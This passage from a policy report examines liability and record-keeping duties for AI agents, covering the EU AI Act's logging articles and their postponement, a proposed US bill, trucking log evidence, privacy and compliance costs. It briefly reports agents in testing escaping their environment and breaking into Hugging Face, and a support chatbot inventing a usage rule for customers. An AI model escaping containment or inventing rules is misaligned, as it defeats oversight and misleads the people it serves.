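Liability can discourage useful products as well as carelessly made ones. A developer that pays for all the harm its agent causes, but collects only part of the benefit as revenue, may keep a worthwhile agent off the market. Trout cites Viscusi and Moore (1993), who found that moderate liability costs were associated with more innovation and very high costs with less. This finding supports concern about extreme liability but not a general exemption for AI.

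The objection is stronger for volunteers who publish open-source software. They earn nothing from it, can't see how others use it and couldn't pay for a large loss. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for the software's defects. This division suits monitoring, because the company controls the finished agent and can record what it does. The exemption generally doesn't cover free software that a business supplies in exchange for personal data, unless the business uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

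### Whether liability makes software makers more careful

There is little direct evidence of how liability affects software makers. American courts have usually treated software as a service outside the rules on defective products, as Haykel explains, so researchers have had few liable makers to compare with the rest. The closest evidence, the earlier comparison of American and British banks, is only suggestive.

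Evidence from other industries on whether liability makes products safer is mixed. In Trout's review, greater liability sometimes had little or no effect, partly because customers already avoid products they know to be dangerous. Customers put similar pressure on the coding company Cursor in April 2025, when its support chatbot invented a rule that they could use only one device. Many canceled their subscriptions, and without a court order the company apologized, issued refunds and promised to label AI-written replies.

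Liability should matter more for harm to outsiders, who have no contract to cancel. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm, and that compulsory insurance can improve the results. Pollution and a leaked address both harm outsiders, but a regulator can inspect an oil well years later, while the evidence of a leaked address may disappear when the trace is deleted.

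The European Commission must evaluate the new EU directive by December 9, 2030, including its costs and benefits, how it compares with rules in other developed countries, and whether companies can get insurance. The directive doesn't specifically require the Commission to assess whether software makers keep better records or cause less harm.

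## Legal duties to keep logs

A legal duty to keep logs applies from the day an agent starts running, whereas a court's presumption about missing records matters only once somebody sues. The duty also sets the same minimum for a company whether it bears 10% of the losses or all of them.

A legal duty to keep logs still needs a penalty for breaking it. In the earlier example, keeping logs left the company $90,000 a year worse off, so it will obey only if it expects to lose more than that by disobeying. If a regulator has a one-in-ten chance of noticing a violation, the penalty has to exceed $900,000.

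A company that logs only to satisfy a legal duty will choose the cheapest format the regulator accepts and may never read the logs. They could help an investigator later, but they wouldn't stop an agent from issuing a duplicate refund.

A uniform duty also applies regardless of how much harm each agent does. If the law required both of the shops compared earlier to run the $25,000 check on outgoing messages, society would gain $47,000 a year at the shop with 200 leaks and lose $17,800 a year at the shop with 20.

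### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logging for "high-risk" systems. These are systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and some that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act's "provider" is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, which would usually be the agent's developer.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
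|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Suppose the online shop buys a second agent, which ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes that the agent's log must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the developer monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The page specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

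The article doesn't specify whether the shop's log must contain the job application, the agent's instructions or its tool calls. A log of only scores and times could show that scores dropped in March, but not what the agent had read.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from Europe's standards bodies, has sections on choosing which events to log and on storage, protection and privacy. As of June, neither this draft nor the international standard on AI logging was final, according to Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

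Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for developers, who must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless data protection law overrides this. The rule covers only logs "under their control", which leaves a gap. If the model provider deletes its inputs and outputs after 30 days, the developer and the shop probably don't break these rules by not having them.

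Article 25 may help close that gap by requiring the developer of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access they will provide. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made breaches of this requirement punishable by fines. A developer could use the agreement to secure longer storage of a supplier's records, but the article sets no storage period.

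The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight of the system to competent people with the authority to do it. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. But the article sets no schedule for reading logs, and it bases monitoring on the developer's instructions, so vague instructions could lead to weak monitoring. The shop must also tell applicants that it uses the agent, but none of these three articles entitles them to see the log.

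### When the duties begin

No company has to comply with these articles yet. The duties for sensitive uses were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the amendment postponed them when it took effect on July 27.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

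The European Union said its reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It didn't change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. New copies of the same model share the exemption, so a developer could release the ranking agent in November 2027 and sell unchanged copies for years without the required logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

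Most agents change too often for this exemption to last long. However, the amendment leaves unclear whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change in design. A developer that wants to keep the exemption therefore has a reason to delay improvements, including switching to safer models.

### Which agents fall outside the Act

These duties don't cover the shop's refund agent, so the Act wouldn't require a log of the $1,800 refund or the leaked address. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* explains that the list of sensitive uses covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Ordinary customer service, programming and travel booking aren't among them. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that a system can't be high-risk under that list if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses.

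More agents could fall under the Act if regulators follow the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the May draft, an agent counts as high-risk if its developer presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the listed uses. Terms of service that ban sorting job applications aren't enough if the advertisements show the agent doing it.

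Developers couldn't easily avoid the rules by splitting a task among several agents. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that the Act's exemption for low-risk tasks won't apply if the agents' combined output materially influences a decision about a person.

The guidelines won't be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If the court agreed with the draft, many general-purpose assistants would need logs. Some developers, though, would spend less by excluding the listed uses in all their materials than by building the logging.

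A deployer can also turn an exempt agent into a high-risk one. If the shop starts using its refund agent to rank applicants, it takes on the developer's duties under the Act. The original developer normally has to help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly said that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system. In that case, the shop might have to build the logging alone.

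### American proposals

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a federal duty for agents that act for consumers. His office presented the plan on June 29 in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation* (2026), and he introduced the bill in the Senate on July 21 as S. 5051, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). Its official title mentions competition and lower costs of switching between online services, but not records. Large platforms would have to admit agents that consumers choose, such as a shopping assistant from another company.

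In return, the agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and accept duties toward users. According to a summary of the June draft from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), an agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user, unless the user had already told it to delete them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that the FTC could deregister providers that break the rules and that civil penalties could apply per user. Such penalties would grow with the number of users affected, regardless of what share of their losses the provider would otherwise bear.

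The deletion option protects users' privacy but can erase records that outsiders may need. Suppose a shopping agent sends a seller 50 false complaints. If the user had told the agent to delete its records, the seller would have to rely on its own records. The bill also wouldn't cover the seller's refund agent, because that agent works for a business.

Warner introduced the bill on the day OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the attack shows why auditable records matter. But the bill's record-keeping duty wouldn't have applied to those agents, because no consumer had chosen them to act on a platform.

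The bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee in July. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, somebody will have to introduce it again.

California already has a narrower duty. Since October 2025, its employment discrimination rules have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. An agent that ranks job applicants could fall under these rules, but one that pays refunds would not. The four-year minimum gives rejected applicants much more time to discover a problem than the EU's six-month minimum.

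### What happened when truckers had to keep electronic logs

American trucking offers a useful test of whether compulsory records prevent harm. Most freight drivers may drive for only 11 hours before they must rest, because tired drivers cause crashes. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made the records easy to falsify. From December 2017, most had to use an electronic device that connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving.

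Drivers, their employers and roadside inspectors can read these logs, and employers must keep them for six months. Federal law lets the Department of Transportation use the data only to enforce its safety and related rules for trucking.

*Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared small trucking companies with large ones, many of which already had electronic logging devices. After strict enforcement of the rule requiring the devices began in April 2018, drivers at small companies broke the limits on hours much less often. But the researchers found no fall in crashes, and violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, rose at small companies. A likely explanation is that drivers who could no longer work extra hours drove faster to finish in time.

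Crashes are rare, so the study could have missed a small benefit, but it is still good evidence that a compulsory log can change the behavior it records without reducing the harm that lawmakers care about. If a law required the shop to log every approval of a refund above $100, for example, staff could split a $180 refund into two payments of $90, and the log would be complete even though nobody had examined the refund.

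The trucking logs changed behavior partly because inspectors read them at the roadside and could order a driver off the road. The AI Act lets national authorities investigate, but Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't require routine inspections of logs.

### Privacy limits and how to respect them

Logging duties conflict with data minimization, the rule in EU privacy law that a company may handle only the personal data it needs for a specific purpose. The European Union stated in the 2026 amendment that data protection law still applies to personal data handled under the AI Act. A company therefore can't use the Act to justify storing every conversation forever. If the Act doesn't require a company to keep logs for its agent, the company needs another legal basis for keeping personal data in those logs.

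Employees have less control over these records than customers do, and an employer could use approval times to rank its staff. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it doesn't require consent or specify how employers may use the logs.

Shorter storage reduces these risks but can destroy evidence. The shop could limit that loss by keeping full traces for 30 days, then only a short entry for each important action. For the leaked address, the entry would contain the time, the type of data, whose it was and who received it. Two years later, the shop could still prove the leak without having kept the conversation, but it couldn't explain why the agent had confused the two customers. It would therefore need to keep the full trace longer whenever somebody complained or an alert went off. For a high-risk agent, the shop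 would also have to check that this schedule met the six-month rule.

Restricting access protects people without deleting anything. Shi and DiFranzo propose showing each audience only what it needs. Developers would get the detailed sequence of steps, while auditors would get the permissions and the version of the policy that applied. A law could also limit how companies use the records, as the trucking law limits government use. For instance, it could let an accident investigator see how quickly an employee approved refunds but forbid the employer to use those times in a performance review.

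Regulators could also scale the duty to the risk. Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies not to log every reasoning step and tool call, and to monitor most closely where mistakes would be most serious. They point to network security, where companies may record only one data packet in 1,000. Sampling at that rate works for spotting traffic patterns, but it would miss almost every message an agent sent to the wrong recipient. For agents, it would make more sense to log every payment, deletion or disclosure of personal data and record much less about harmless steps.

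The AI Act sets its duties according to the area in which a system is used. It will cover an agent that only ranks job applicants but not one that can pay out $10,000 without approval. This makes sense for a law focused on health, safety and fundamental rights, but it leaves out many of the financial losses that better agent records could prevent.

### Costs for small and large developers

Like an audit, a logging duty costs a small developer much more per customer than it costs a large developer. The figures below are made up and assume that the large developer spends five times as much on building and documenting its logs because it has more products.

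| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 5 | 5,000 |
| Building and documenting the logs | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Storage, at $20 per customer | $100 | $100,000 |
| Cost per customer | $12,020 | $80 |

The small developer would have to raise its prices sharply or leave the market, while the cost would barely affect the large one. Strict logging duties could therefore leave customers with fewer suppliers.

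The 2026 amendment lets smaller companies use a simplified form for technical documentation and takes their size into account in the quality management rules. But the logging articles do not exempt them. This is sensible, since a small developer's agent can leak an address as easily as a large one's.

The maximum fine for breaching the logging duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A small developer with €2 million in revenue would therefore pay at most €60,000. If it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, its expected fine would be at most €6,000, far less than the logs would probably cost. The developer may worry more that a regulator will order its product off the market.

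Cheaper compliance would help small developers without weakening the duty. If an approved, ready-made logging component cut the small developer's setup cost from $60,000 to $10,000, its cost per customer would fall to $2,020. Regulators could encourage this by publishing a list of required log entries and a free program that checks whether a developer's logs contain them.
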